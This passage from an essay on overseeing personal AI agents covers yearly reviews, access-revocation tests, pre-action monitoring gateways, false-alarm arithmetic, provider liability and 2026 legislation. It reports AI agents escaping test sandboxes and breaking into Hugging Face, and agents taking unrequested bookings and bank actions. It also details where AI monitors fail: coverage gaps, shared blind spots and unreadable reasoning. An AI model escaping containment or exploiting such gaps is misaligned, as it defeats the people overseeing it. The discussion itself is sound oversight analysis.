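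To check what has changed since the last review, the owner needs the provider's release notes and a dated copy of last year's terms. It is a bad sign if a setting has changed without the owner changing it, or if a new ability falls under an old permission. The owner can turn the new ability off, or try it on a task where a mistake would do little harm before renewing.

The review should next cover errors and complaints, most of which the owner will learn about from outside the log. Only 11 of the 59 incidents on Manifold's list were discovered through a security control. The owner can search their mail for words like "refund", "wrong" and "did you mean to", and ask the three or four people who hear from the agent most often whether anything odd has happened. One strange email may be a slip, but if two people who don't know each other make the same complaint, the owner should look for a faulty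 instruction or memory entry behind it. After finding the cause, the owner should also report it to the provider.

### Testing that access has ended

The eighth step is to withdraw one permission and check whether the agent stops using it. Disconnecting an account may not be enough, as the Instinct tester found when she still received an inbox summary afterwards.

The summary has at least three possible explanations. Instinct might still have had access to her mail, which would be a failure of revocation. It might have copied the mail earlier and summarised the copy, which would be a deletion problem. Or a task might already have been queued when she disconnected, in which case the problem might clear up by itself overnight. If the summary mentioned an email that arrived after she disconnected, she could tell that Instinct still had access.

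An owner can build the test around that difference. After disconnecting the agent from an email account, the owner notes the time and sends that account a message with an invented detail, such as a dentist's appointment with a Dr Quillfeather. The next day the owner asks the agent about upcoming appointments, and looks for Dr Quillfeather in its next scheduled summary. If the name turns up, and nobody has given it to the agent some other way, the agent still has access. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that access has ended, because an agent can have access to a message without mentioning it. The account's own list of connected apps and recent sign-ins is better evidence than this test, and certainly better than the agent's word. This matters for Instinct because users can revoke its access to Google by asking the agent itself.

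Deletion, which the other Instinct tester could not get, needs a separate check, because the agent may well still know things from before the disconnection even if nothing has malfunctioned. ChatGPT users have to delete chats, saved files and memories separately. Disconnecting the password manager 1Password from a dot would presumably leave the dot signed in to any website where a session was still open. Clearing the cookies in its cloud browser signs it out.

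A successful test is therefore good evidence only about the kind of access tested. An owner who lets an agent use both connected apps and saved logins should test one of each. If a test fails, the owner can revoke access through the account itself, change the password, sign out of all sessions and send the agent's provider a deletion request. ConductAtlas notes that California's privacy law gives OpenAI 45 days to respond to such a request. Renewing the agent's other permissions would be unwise until the owner knows why the test failed.

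### Renewing authority in the example household

In the last step, the owner decides what to do with each permission on the list from step two. The owner can renew it as it stands, narrow it (by letting the agent draft mail but not send it, or by lowering a spending limit from $2,000 to $200), or let it end. If the records don't show how the agent used a permission, the owner has no basis for renewing it and should do so only if the worst possible misuse would be trivial. The owner should record each decision, with its date and reason, somewhere the agent can't write to, because next year's review starts from that record.

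Suppose the example household's agent has, besides its 20 permissions, 120 memory entries and 15 standing instructions. Over the year it made 150 payments, entered into 12 contracts or subscriptions and sent four messages a day. The times below are guesses that assume the owner can see the agent's memory and has a full year's log.

| Step | Work | Minutes | Can it wait for a yearly date? |
|---|---|---|---|
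| 1. Agents and sub-agents | Search statements and connected apps | 10 | Yes |
| 2. Accounts, permissions, limits | 20 permissions, 1 minute each | 20 | Yes |
| 3. Standing instructions | 15 instructions, 1 minute each | 15 | Yes, unless the owner's life changes |
| 4. Memory | 120 entries, 15 seconds each | 30 | Yes, except for health and safety |
| 5. Money, contracts, messages | 150 payments, 12 contracts, 120 messages | 120 | No |
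| 6. Model, tools and terms | Release notes and old terms | 20 | No |
| 7. Errors and complaints | Mail search, a few conversations | 20 | No |
| 8. Revocation test | One permission, checked over a week | 20 | Yes, unless the owner already suspects a problem |
| 9. Renew, narrow or end | 20 permissions, 2 minutes each | 40 | Yes, with earlier withdrawal at any time |

The total is 295 minutes, or just under five hours. The table includes time to read only the 120 messages that went to people the agent had never written to before. Reading all 1,460 messages at 20 seconds each would take about eight hours and bring the review to more than twelve. Checking only the 120 is a reasonable way to look for private information sent to strangers, but it would miss a medical detail sent to the owner's brother instead of the owner's wife.

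Step five can't wait for the yearly review because refund periods and deadlines for disputing a card charge usually run out within weeks or a few months. Payments and contracts take up 80 of its 120 minutes, or less than seven minutes a month if the owner checks them when the card statement arrives. The owner should check changes to the model or the terms when the provider announces them, and complaints on the day they arrive, because an agent that has sent one private detail to the wrong person may do it again the next day. The six steps that can wait for the yearly review take two and a quarter hours.

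## The case for continuous monitoring

The example household's five-hour review comes after every action in the log, so even a longer review could not prevent any of them. Because only a check that comes before an action can stop it from taking effect, an agent that acts all day needs continuous monitoring. For example, a monitor that holds an email for ten seconds can keep a friend's diagnosis from reaching the wrong person.

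Faults also repeat. If an agent has saved the wrong address for the owner's accountant, it will send the next tax document there too. A monitor that stops the second document limits the damage to one, while a yearly reviewer may find that a dozen have already gone to the wrong address.

The most prominent recent incident supports this view, though people disagree about its lesson. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reports that the physicist Barak Shoshany took the break-in to show that containment and monitoring are "disproven". Henry replies that OpenAI's monitor was not running on those tests, and quotes the company's estimate that the monitor would have alerted the security team "more than a day before"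 the breach. Henry's argument about monitoring is stronger, since a breach that happened while the monitor was off is little evidence against monitoring. But the estimate is OpenAI's assessment of its own tool, made after the breach.

### From a proposed action to a decision

A monitor can stop an action only if the action has to pass through it. The design therefore starts with a gateway between the agent and the owner's accounts. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes such a layer, which checks the agent's dealings with its tools and data and records them for later audit. The layer enforces a written specification of what the software may do and when it must pause for a person, so the limits don't depend on the agent restraining itself. Nannini and colleagues also want limits on an agent's privileges enforced outside the language model, where the loss of an instruction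 like Yue's cannot remove them.

The gateway first applies fixed rules. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) mentions Google's version, a policy engine that compares each proposed action with predefined rules and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm. A household might require confirmation for any payment over $200, any message to a new recipient and any deletion. Such rules are predictable and cheap to run, but they ignore context. The example household's agent wrote to 120 new people in a year, so the rule on new recipients alone would interrupt the owner more than twice a week, usually unnecessarily. A spending cap would not have stopped Yeh's agent, because reserving a table costs nothing until the diner cancels.

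An AI monitor then scores each proposed action that the rules let through. It compares the action with the owner's request and the agent's recent steps, and estimates how likely the owner would be to object. Yeh's unrequested reservation should get a high score. Access to the agent's written reasoning also helps. According to Charnock and colleagues, the independent evaluator METR found that it raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%.

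The monitor may share the agent's blind spots. If the agent mistook Yeh's question for a request to book, a monitor built on the same model might make the same mistake. Suppose four of the household's ten harmful actions came from misreadings that both systems share, and the monitor caught one of those four but 90% of the other six. It would catch only about six of the ten.

A provider can make the monitor less likely to miss the same things as the agent by using a different model for it and by showing it the owner's own words instead of the agent's summary of them. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, a forum post, notes that Anthropic has built separate safety classifiers rather than relying only on the main model. Separate systems can still share gaps if one company trained both on the same idea of harm. Fixed rules are the best protection against shared gaps, because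 a rule that checks only the recipient does not depend on interpreting the request.

Checking every action with a large model would also be expensive. The usual solution is a cascade, which runs a cheap check on everything and a thorough one only on what the cheap check flags. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes two such systems, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both start with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and pass suspicious cases to a language model. They are designed to detect people misusing a model, but the savings should carry over to detecting an agent's mistakes. If a cheap check cost a tenth of a cent and a thorough one five cents, thorough checks on all 18,250 actions would cost the household $912.50 a year. A cascade that passed on about 190 of them would cost about $28. These prices are invented, but the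 ratio explains why companies build monitors this way.

Privacy is harder to protect. To judge a message, the monitor has to read both it and the message that prompted it, which may come from someone who never agreed to be monitored. Muse and dots already run on their providers' computers, so a monitor there adds less exposure than it might seem to. The new risk is that the provider may store flagged material and show it to its staff. This material will often be the most private, because a good monitor should flag things like a medical detail in an outgoing email. A provider could limit the harm by keeping only a score and a short reason for each action that passes, and by letting the owner, not an employee, review the flagged ones. Fixed rules intrude less, since a spending cap needs only the amount of a payment.

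### Block, ask or log

Thresholds turn the score into a decision. The gateway logs a low-scoring action and lets it proceed, asks the owner about a doubtful one, and blocks one that breaks a firm rule or is almost certainly wrong. The point at which it should ask depends on what a mistake would cost. If p is the probability that the action is harmful, H the loss if it is, and c the cost of interrupting the owner, then asking is worthwhile when

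p × H > c.

Suppose an interruption costs the owner the equivalent of $1. For a booking that could lead to a $200 fee, the gateway should ask if the chance of harm is above 0.5%. For a $5 purchase, it should ask only if the chance is above 20%. In the example household, an average action has a 0.055% chance of being harmful, so the gateway should ask about a $200 booking only if something about it looks odd. But if the owner would pay $5,000 to avoid disclosing a medical condition, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and the gateway should ask before every such disclosure. The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, so that about one in ten of the actions scored at 10% is harmful.

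A doubtful action has to wait for the owner's answer, and the owner may be asleep. An email can usually wait until morning, but concert tickets may sell out by then, so the owner has to decide in advance which actions may go ahead without a reply. If the monitor stops working, the gateway should hold payments and outgoing messages until the monitor is back. Otherwise the household would repeat the mistake that left OpenAI's July tests unmonitored.

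The case for monitoring is strongest when the monitor checks an action before the agent takes it, but many monitors don't work that way. Charnock and colleagues point out that monitoring inside AI companies often runs separately from the agent's work, so the harm may be done before anyone reviews the alert. Such a monitor is a very fast review after the fact. It can stop a fault from recurring, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

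Even a quick emergency stop may be too slow. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's safeguards from training to release, including sandboxes, blocking and monitoring. In research work, the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That is quick for a large research system, but a household agent could send several emails in that time, so the gateway has to hold emails before they leave.

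### Risk tiers and earned autonomy

Since the right threshold depends on the possible loss, it makes sense to sort actions into tiers before scoring them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, asks organisations to require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has marked as off limits. OpenAI's earlier web-browsing agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks outright. A household version might look like this:

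| Tier | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searches, price checks, opening mail | Log |
| Easily reversed | Calendar entries, drafts | Score, and ask only if something looks very odd |
| Costly to reverse | Payments under $200, messages to known contacts | Score, and ask at a lower threshold |
| Irreversible or binding | Private details, deletions, contracts, new recipients | Always ask |
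| Forbidden | Changing the agent's own permissions or its log | Block |

The tiers can change over time. Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with tight limits and earns looser ones through a good record. For example, the owner might approve every restaurant booking in the first month, and after that only those with a cancellation fee. Autonomy should also be able to shrink, and Amazon Web Services recommends that it fall automatically when a system detects a security problem. Some evidence suggests that people adjust in this way by themselves. Anthropic found that experienced users of its agents let more actions through without approval but also interrupted the agents more often.

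How long a record has to be before it justifies more freedom is partly a matter of statistics. If an agent has taken n similar actions without a single harmful one, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of harm is below roughly

3 / n.

The example household's agent takes 50 actions a day, so two months (3,000 actions) without harm would show that fewer than one action in 1,000 is harmful. But it makes only 150 payments a year, so a full year without a harmful payment would show only that the rate for payments is below 2%. That is little reassurance if one bad payment could empty an account. Two months of harmless calendar entries provide almost no evidence about payments, so the agent has to earn autonomy separately for each kind of action.

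The record is also meaningful only if somebody would have noticed a harmful action, and it applies only to a particular version of the agent. Nannini and colleagues treat behaviour that drifts after approval as one of the main unsolved problems for agents under EU law. When the provider replaces the model, the new agent keeps the old one's privileges, so the cautious course is to move it back down a tier for a few weeks.

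The limits in the Ethereum draft standard never loosen, so an agent cannot earn more autonomy. This would suit few households, because an owner who has approved the same weekly grocery order 40 times will want the agent to stop asking.

### False alarms in the example household

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose the example household's monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The agent took 18,250 actions, of which 10 were harmful and 18,240 were not. The monitor therefore gives

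0.90 × 10 = 9 true alerts

0.01 × 18,240 ≈ 182 false alerts.

Only 9 of 191 alerts are real, or about one in 21. The owner gets an alert roughly every other day, but a real one only about every six weeks on average. An owner who has dismissed 20 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next alert without reading it.

If the monitor wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless actions, false alerts fall to about 18 a year. The owner then gets an alert about every two weeks, and one in three is real. At a minute per alert, the time the owner spends checking them falls from a little over three hours a year to less than half an hour. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add only one true alert a year, so at this stage reducing false alerts helps the owner more.

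Limiting alerts to the types of action that can do more harm gives a similar improvement. Most actions in the log, such as checking a price, can do little harm. If the monitor raises alerts only about the 150 payments, 12 contracts and 1,460 messages, and all ten harmful actions are among those 1,622, the original 1% rate produces only 16 false alerts.

| Actions that can raise an alert | Harmless actions wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
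|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18,250 | 1% | 9 | 182 | 1 in 21 |
| All 18,250 | 0.1% | 9 | 18 | 1 in 3 |
| 1,622 payments, contracts and messages | 1% | 9 | 16 | About 1 in 3 |

Sorting actions by risk therefore helps the owner about as much as using a monitor that raises a tenth as many false flags. The estimate in the last row is somewhat optimistic, because payments and messages are harder to judge than price checks. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of them, the owner would get about 81 false alerts, and only one alert in ten would be real.

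The problem is worse for busier agents. If the agent took 500 actions a day and the number of harmful ones stayed at ten, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce five false alarms a day, and about one alert in 200 would be real. As agents do more, their monitors have to become more accurate to keep the alerts worth reading.

In every version, the monitor misses one harmful action a year. No alert prompts the owner to search for it, and a quiet monitor may make them less inclined to look.

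### Inspectors who stay on site

There is a similar dispute about how outsiders should check AI developers. Charnock and colleagues favour embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access much like an employee's. They recommend a continuous presence over fixed visits or visits that last as long as the work requires.

Their main reason is that a developer's systems can change between visits. A developer may deploy a new model internally, give it more tools or alter its monitoring the week after the evaluators leave, and nobody outside the company would know until the next visit. Evaluators who stay can look into such changes as they happen, check whether a promised fix still works months later, and don't have to relearn the company's systems each time. They can also respond quickly to an incident. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, arrived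 at OpenAI only after the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned for two days on site and needed six, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000.

Regulators in other industries already use continuous monitoring. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners on site at those with assets above $500 billion. In American meat plants, workers may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

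The point about change also applies to households. After dots gained the ability to sign in to websites, an owner who reviewed them once a year could have gone ten months without considering what that meant. Charnock and colleagues concede that periodic reviews may be enough for systems that change slowly, but personal agents change quickly.

A household would have no equivalent of these inspectors, who are trained, independent of the plant or bank, and backed by a regulator. It would have software, most likely supplied by the company that sold it the agent. Inspectors also do a different job. Those resident at a nuclear plant examine how it is run, but they don't approve each turn of a valve, and in an emergency they rely on automatic systems and the plant's own operators to shut down the reactor. The gateway corresponds to those automatic systems. The inspector corresponds to someone who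 checks that the gateway works, and in a household only the owner is available to do that. Meat inspection comes closest to checking work as it happens, and it is practical because a slaughter line does the same thing all day in one place.

Cost also matters. Regulators station people permanently where a failure would be disastrous, and the $500 billion threshold excludes nearly every bank in the country. A household falls far below that threshold, so the comparison supports continuous automatic checks, which cost little per action, much better than it supports continuous human attention.

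### Monitors in production in late 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines the system the company uses to monitor its own internal agents. The system is another cascade, on a scale no household could build for itself. It uses activation probes, a model that reviews what the agents do, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, with a human response at the end. According to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, the probes inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or small unit of text, that it produces.

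Published catch rates are decent but leave room for serious failures. Anthropic has reported rates above 80%, according to Charnock and colleagues. In another test, the monitors it uses during training reliably detected around 90% of known reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a model a high score without doing the task properly. The 90% assumed for the example household is therefore near the top of what a leading laboratory has reported, and those results were for different kinds of misbehaviour. A catch rate also means little without a false-flag rate, since a monitor that flagged every action would catch all misbehaviour.

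Gaps in a monitor's coverage may matter more than its accuracy. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, yet the July break-in came from tests where the monitor was not running. OpenAI has since required monitoring for more of its training and testing. In the example household, 0.1% of the log would be 18 actions, enough to include all ten harmful ones. In early 2026, METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed calls to sub-agents entirely. An owner whose agent delegates work would want to know whether the monitor also covers the sub-agents.

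An alert then has to reach someone who acts on it. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the later stages of its monitoring, where software summarises flagged activity and people review it. It also sometimes changes its filters without testing how many harmful cases they now discard. For a personal agent, the last stage is a notification on the owner's phone, which competes with other notifications for the owner's attention.

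Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may also be getting weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, so the problem affects consumers too. METR's increase from 52% to 80% depended on having useful reasoning to read.

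The natural replacement is to read the model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense. An owner should therefore trust a hard spending limit more than a provider's assurance that its monitor will notice an odd payment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also treats monitoring as one of several methods, including fixed tests and adversarial audits, that each have their own shortcomings.

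Nearly all these figures come from companies describing their own systems, and a provider that monitors its own agent has a conflict of interest. Customers notice every false alarm but may never learn of a harmful action that the monitor let through, so the easiest way to keep them happy is to have the monitor raise fewer alarms. Meta supplies both Muse and Sentinel, the agent that checks Muse, and an owner cannot see the threshold Meta has set.

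Outside scrutiny has begun, but it covers AI companies rather than each owner's agent. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised an outside team ongoing access. If these evaluators publish catch rates and false-flag rates for consumer agents, owners will be able to compare products. Owners can already get a second monitor for payments, independent of the agent's provider, because many banks send an alert for every card transaction above an amount the customer chooses.

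## The case for putting the duty on providers instead of owners

An owner who renews every permission and answers every alert is still overseeing a system that someone else built. The provider chooses the model, decides what the log records and sets the threshold at which the monitor alerts the owner, and it can change any of these quickly. Owners have no access to the model or the software around it, and few would have the skill or time to inspect them anyway. Supporters of provider duties therefore want the company that can find and fix a fault to be responsible for it.

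The provider can also see patterns that no owner can. Suppose an update makes an agent misread cancellation terms once a year in one household out of 100. Of every 100 owners, 99 find nothing at their yearly review, and the other finds one odd fee and assumes it was a one-off mistake. A provider with a million customers has 10,000 such cases on its own computers and can correct the fault with one change. If all million owners did the example household's five-hour review, they would spend five million hours a year and still be unable to fix the model.

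### Hidden information, hidden action and divided loyalty

Economists would call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder or a client, hands work to an agent who knows more and may want something different. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this theory to AI, along with the common law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others.

The principal lacks some information even before choosing an agent. A job candidate knows more about their own weaknesses than the employer does, and someone choosing between Muse and a dot can't tell which is better at reading cancellation terms. This can hurt careful companies, because customers won't pay extra for care they can't detect.

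Other problems arise after the work begins, when the principal can't observe what the agent does or judge how well it does it. If an agent buys a $300 flight, the owner sees that flight but not the $220 one the agent passed over. To check, the owner would have to repeat the search, which is the job the agent was supposed to do for them.

Human agents are disloyal mainly out of self-interest. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence of anything similar in AI agents, but the companies that build them have their own interests. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), gives the example of Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from competing websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Amazon doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs its own products against the alternatives. The brief documents that Amazon has an incentive to steer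 shoppers. It doesn't document a case of Amazon doing so, though a customer would have trouble detecting one.

### Why Kolt doubts the usual remedies

Principals usually deal with these problems through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that all three may work poorly for AI agents.

A bonus gives a human agent a reason to do what the principal wants, but an AI agent has no use for money. A company that trained one to want money would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. Many faults also come from a lack of competence, which a bonus can't fix, as when Yeh's agent reserved a table even though it gained nothing by doing so.

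Agents are hard to monitor because they work too fast and do too much for a person to follow, and they can fail in unexpected ways. Some work is hard to judge even with a complete record, such as whether an agent ran an online shop well. People also tend to use agents for work they lack the skill or time to do, which makes it hard for them to check the results. Kolt considers using other AI systems as monitors promising but risky, partly because they may encourage people to trust agents too much. Even when a monitor identifies a problem, someone may still have to correct it.

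The gateway described earlier partly answers the point about speed but does much less about quality, since it can't easily detect that a $180 hotel was a poor choice. Kolt's objections apply more strongly to a yearly review, in which a person without the provider's tools tries to judge a year of work that they delegated to save time.

Enforcement fails for much the same reason as incentives. Software doesn't learn from being dismissed or fined, so a penalty has to fall on a person or a company to change behaviour. Kolt would allocate liability partly according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. For most household faults, the provider meets both criteria. This is less clearly so when an owner has ignored three warnings, and Kolt would hold users accountable too.

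### What an owner's signature changes

If owners had to sign off on their agents each year, a provider could respond to a complaint by pointing to the owner's signature. The owner may have approved a permission called "send email" without knowing that the agent would send a friend's diagnosis to a colleague. The signature would make the owner look responsible, but the agent would be no less likely to disclose something similar again.

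Michael Jensen and William Meckling, economists whose work Kolt draws on, divided the cost of delegation into three parts:

agency cost = M + B + R

Here M is what the principal spends on monitoring, B is what the agent spends on assuring the principal that it will behave well, and R is the remaining loss. For a personal agent, the provider pays for B. Suppose harmful actions cost the example household $400 a year, and the provider could halve that by spending $20 per customer on better testing. If the household bears its own losses, spending the $20 saves the provider nothing unless unhappy customers would otherwise leave. If the provider has to repay the losses, the same $20 saves it $200. A yearly review adds about $100 to M, valuing the owner's five hours at $20 each, and gives the provider no new reason to test.

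These figures are invented. Full repayment would give owners less reason to lower a needlessly high spending limit, and providers would pass some of the cost on in their prices. Having the owner pay the first $50 of each loss, as an insurance policy might, would leave both the owner and the provider with some reason to prevent losses.

### Duties for providers

Narrow permissions by default would leave owners much less to clean up in a yearly review. Genasci Smith and colleagues, like Vogel, favour them, and want the law to limit agents to the data and access that an instruction requires. They also want technical standards to favour short-lived credentials for a single task. An agent claiming a refund could get access to one receipt and one shop account, and lose both when the money arrived, so the owner would have no access to renew.

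Providers may not do this unprompted. Authorization is still optional in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Early versions of iOS and Android similarly left personal data largely open to apps. Apple and Google gave people direct control only after several years, a series of scandals and action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

Genasci Smith and colleagues mainly propose a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. It would apply to the companies that develop and deploy agents, because software has no assets and nobody can sue it. These companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, avoid steering users towards their own products in ways that materially harm users' interests, and get informed consent before using users' data for anything beyond the users' instructions. Certain high-stakes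 actions would also need the user's advance consent. The duty would start in regulated fields such as health care and finance.

They argue that disclosure alone is not enough, because it only helps consumers who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. The same objection applies to a yearly review. They also doubt that private lawsuits could enforce a duty of loyalty, since an owner rarely sees disloyalty and each loss is small. But loyalty addresses only some of the faults that matter to a household. Neither Stanton's email nor Yeh's table seems to have involved a conflict of interest. A loyal provider can still sell an agent that misunderstands people, so providers need a duty of care as well.

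Independent testing would help show whether a provider had taken that care. Vogel and Kolt both favour outside scrutiny, and Kolt also supports giving auditors more access to the underlying models, including their code and training data. Testers can measure how often an agent books a table when someone only asked about one, but they can't tell a particular owner whether it happened on a given day.

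Agent identification would help a bank or shop refuse requests that go beyond what the owner allowed. It can't do that when an agent signs in with its owner's password, because the agent looks like the owner. Genasci Smith and colleagues want credentials that establish who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorized. Kolt discusses a similar proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues that combines identifiers with real-time monitoring and logs, and quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who fears that agents nobody can identify or turn off will end up like space junk. An identifier would also help the owner of a forgotten agent, since the bank could say which company's software had been signing in. But a shop that can recognise agents can also block them or show them worse prices.

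Public reporting is the least developed of these ideas. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require providers to tell the FTC about unauthorized actions, financial damage and major departures from instructions, with shorter deadlines for worse incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Neither would give owners a regular public account of how an agent performs after its release. A useful account would include the number of confirmed unauthorized actions per million actions, the time the provider took to fix each kind, and the rates at which its monitor catches unauthorized actions and raises false flags. If providers published this every quarter, owners would have better evidence than anecdotes when deciding whether to renew.

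### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The most direct attempt to write such duties into American law is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia. Warner released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026), and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as pending there. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

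The *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would give people a right to appoint an agent to act for them on large online platforms. In exchange, the agent's provider would have to register with the FTC, which could revoke the registration for violations. The agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's "directions or reasonable expectations". It would have to show the care of an ordinarily prudent person, use data only for the service the user delegated, and get express permission before passing its authority to another company's agent. No contract or consent could waive these duties, so an owner's signature would not release the provider from them.

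Two other provisions matter for a yearly review. The agent must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, although the draft doesn't say for how long. The user must also have an easy way to revoke the agent's authority. But unlike the CFPB's one-year rule for financial data, the draft doesn't make permission expire, so it does little to protect an owner who has forgotten about the agent.

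Enforcement under the draft is also weaker than one would expect from its list of duties. The FTC may let providers register by attesting to their own compliance, and evaluation can take up to 180 days, so an agent might work for months before anyone checks it. Independent bodies could certify agents and reassess them periodically, and a certified agent would be presumed to comply. The draft attributes violations to the provider when they form a "pattern or practice", and a single unwanted dinner reservation would not meet that standard.

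Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't specify who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. If someone asks for a good hotel in New York and the agent books one that costs far more than they expected, it's unclear whether the traveller, hotel, platform or provider should pay. The firm also notes that the bill has agents enter platforms through a separate interface, and doesn't address agents that control a browser and act as the user. Dots can already sign in to websites that way.

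The bill still leaves some owners responsible, because the draft counts a person who operates an agent on their own behalf as a provider. Someone running OpenClaw at home could have to register with the FTC and take reasonable measures to keep the agent within its duties, although that person is probably less able to test the underlying model than the company that trained it.

### California and the European Union

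Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A provider therefore cannot blame the agent as though it were an independent person.

The word "used" means that California's bar applies to owners as well. If an agent sent a defamatory email, neither the provider nor the owner could defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone. The law leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so the provider and the owner can still blame each other. A provider could say that the owner set a reckless spending limit, and might try to use a skipped yearly review as evidence of carelessness.

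The EU's AI Act goes further, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, not over-trusting them and stopping them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 72 requires providers to keep monitoring their systems after sale. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so logs kept only for that minimum would cover half of the year under review.

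These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A private owner has none of a deployer's duties under the EU AI Act, because both Article 2(10) and the Act's definition of a deployer exclude personal use. A self-employed plumber whose agent answers customers' mail would be a deployer, because that use is professional. The exception doesn't cover providers, so a high-risk agent would still need proper oversight features in a private home.

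For most households, the larger obstacle is that their agents may not count as high-risk. An agent that books dinner and sorts mail does not obviously fit any of the listed uses, so Article 14 may never apply to it. Genasci Smith and colleagues criticise the Act on similar grounds, because a list of uses drawn up in advance will miss harms such as an agent favouring products that earn its provider a commission without telling the owner.

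### Banks and personal agents in October 2026

While legislators were working on these rules, three American banks, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America, said in October 2026 that they were restricting outside agents' access to customers' accounts. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi bars these agents from logging in or making transactions but still lets customers share read-only data with certain open banking services. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is keeping its limits until it has protocols for who is liable when an AI authorizes a payment.

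On October 22, Axios reported that some agents had attempted actions inside bank accounts that their users did not appear to have requested. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) quotes an Axios reporter explaining that, in many cases, customers had broken their bank's terms by giving their username or password to an agent the bank had not vetted. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) adds that Morgan Stanley was blocking outside agents although it had seen no rogue ones. Charles Schwab's chief executive received a daily count of blocked agents and said there were not many.

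This is thin evidence of widespread misbehaviour, and it comes largely from unnamed people and from banks, which also have money at stake. Albu notes that lenders were telling regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which customers might welcome. Tech Policy Press argues more generally that truly independent agents could help people find the best deals and get past manipulative website design.

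The banks do have a serious point about liability. An industry source told Dunya News that a transaction doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer shared the login. Under Regulation E, the American rule on electronic transfers, a customer who gives someone the means of access is generally responsible for that person's transfers until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The rule was written for people, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that existing payment rules don't neatly fit autonomous software. An owner who disconnects an agent would still be wise to tell both the bank and the provider. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair.

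A bank's block works immediately and protects owners who never review anything. But the owner has no say in it, and the bank may be protecting its deposits as much as its customers. Warner's bill would limit the power to block agents that use its interfaces. Its June draft covers personal finance services with more than 50 million American customers. These services could turn away unregistered agents and set reasonable security standards, but they would have to report each refusal under those standards to the FTC, and the agent's provider could appeal.

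### What a provider cannot know

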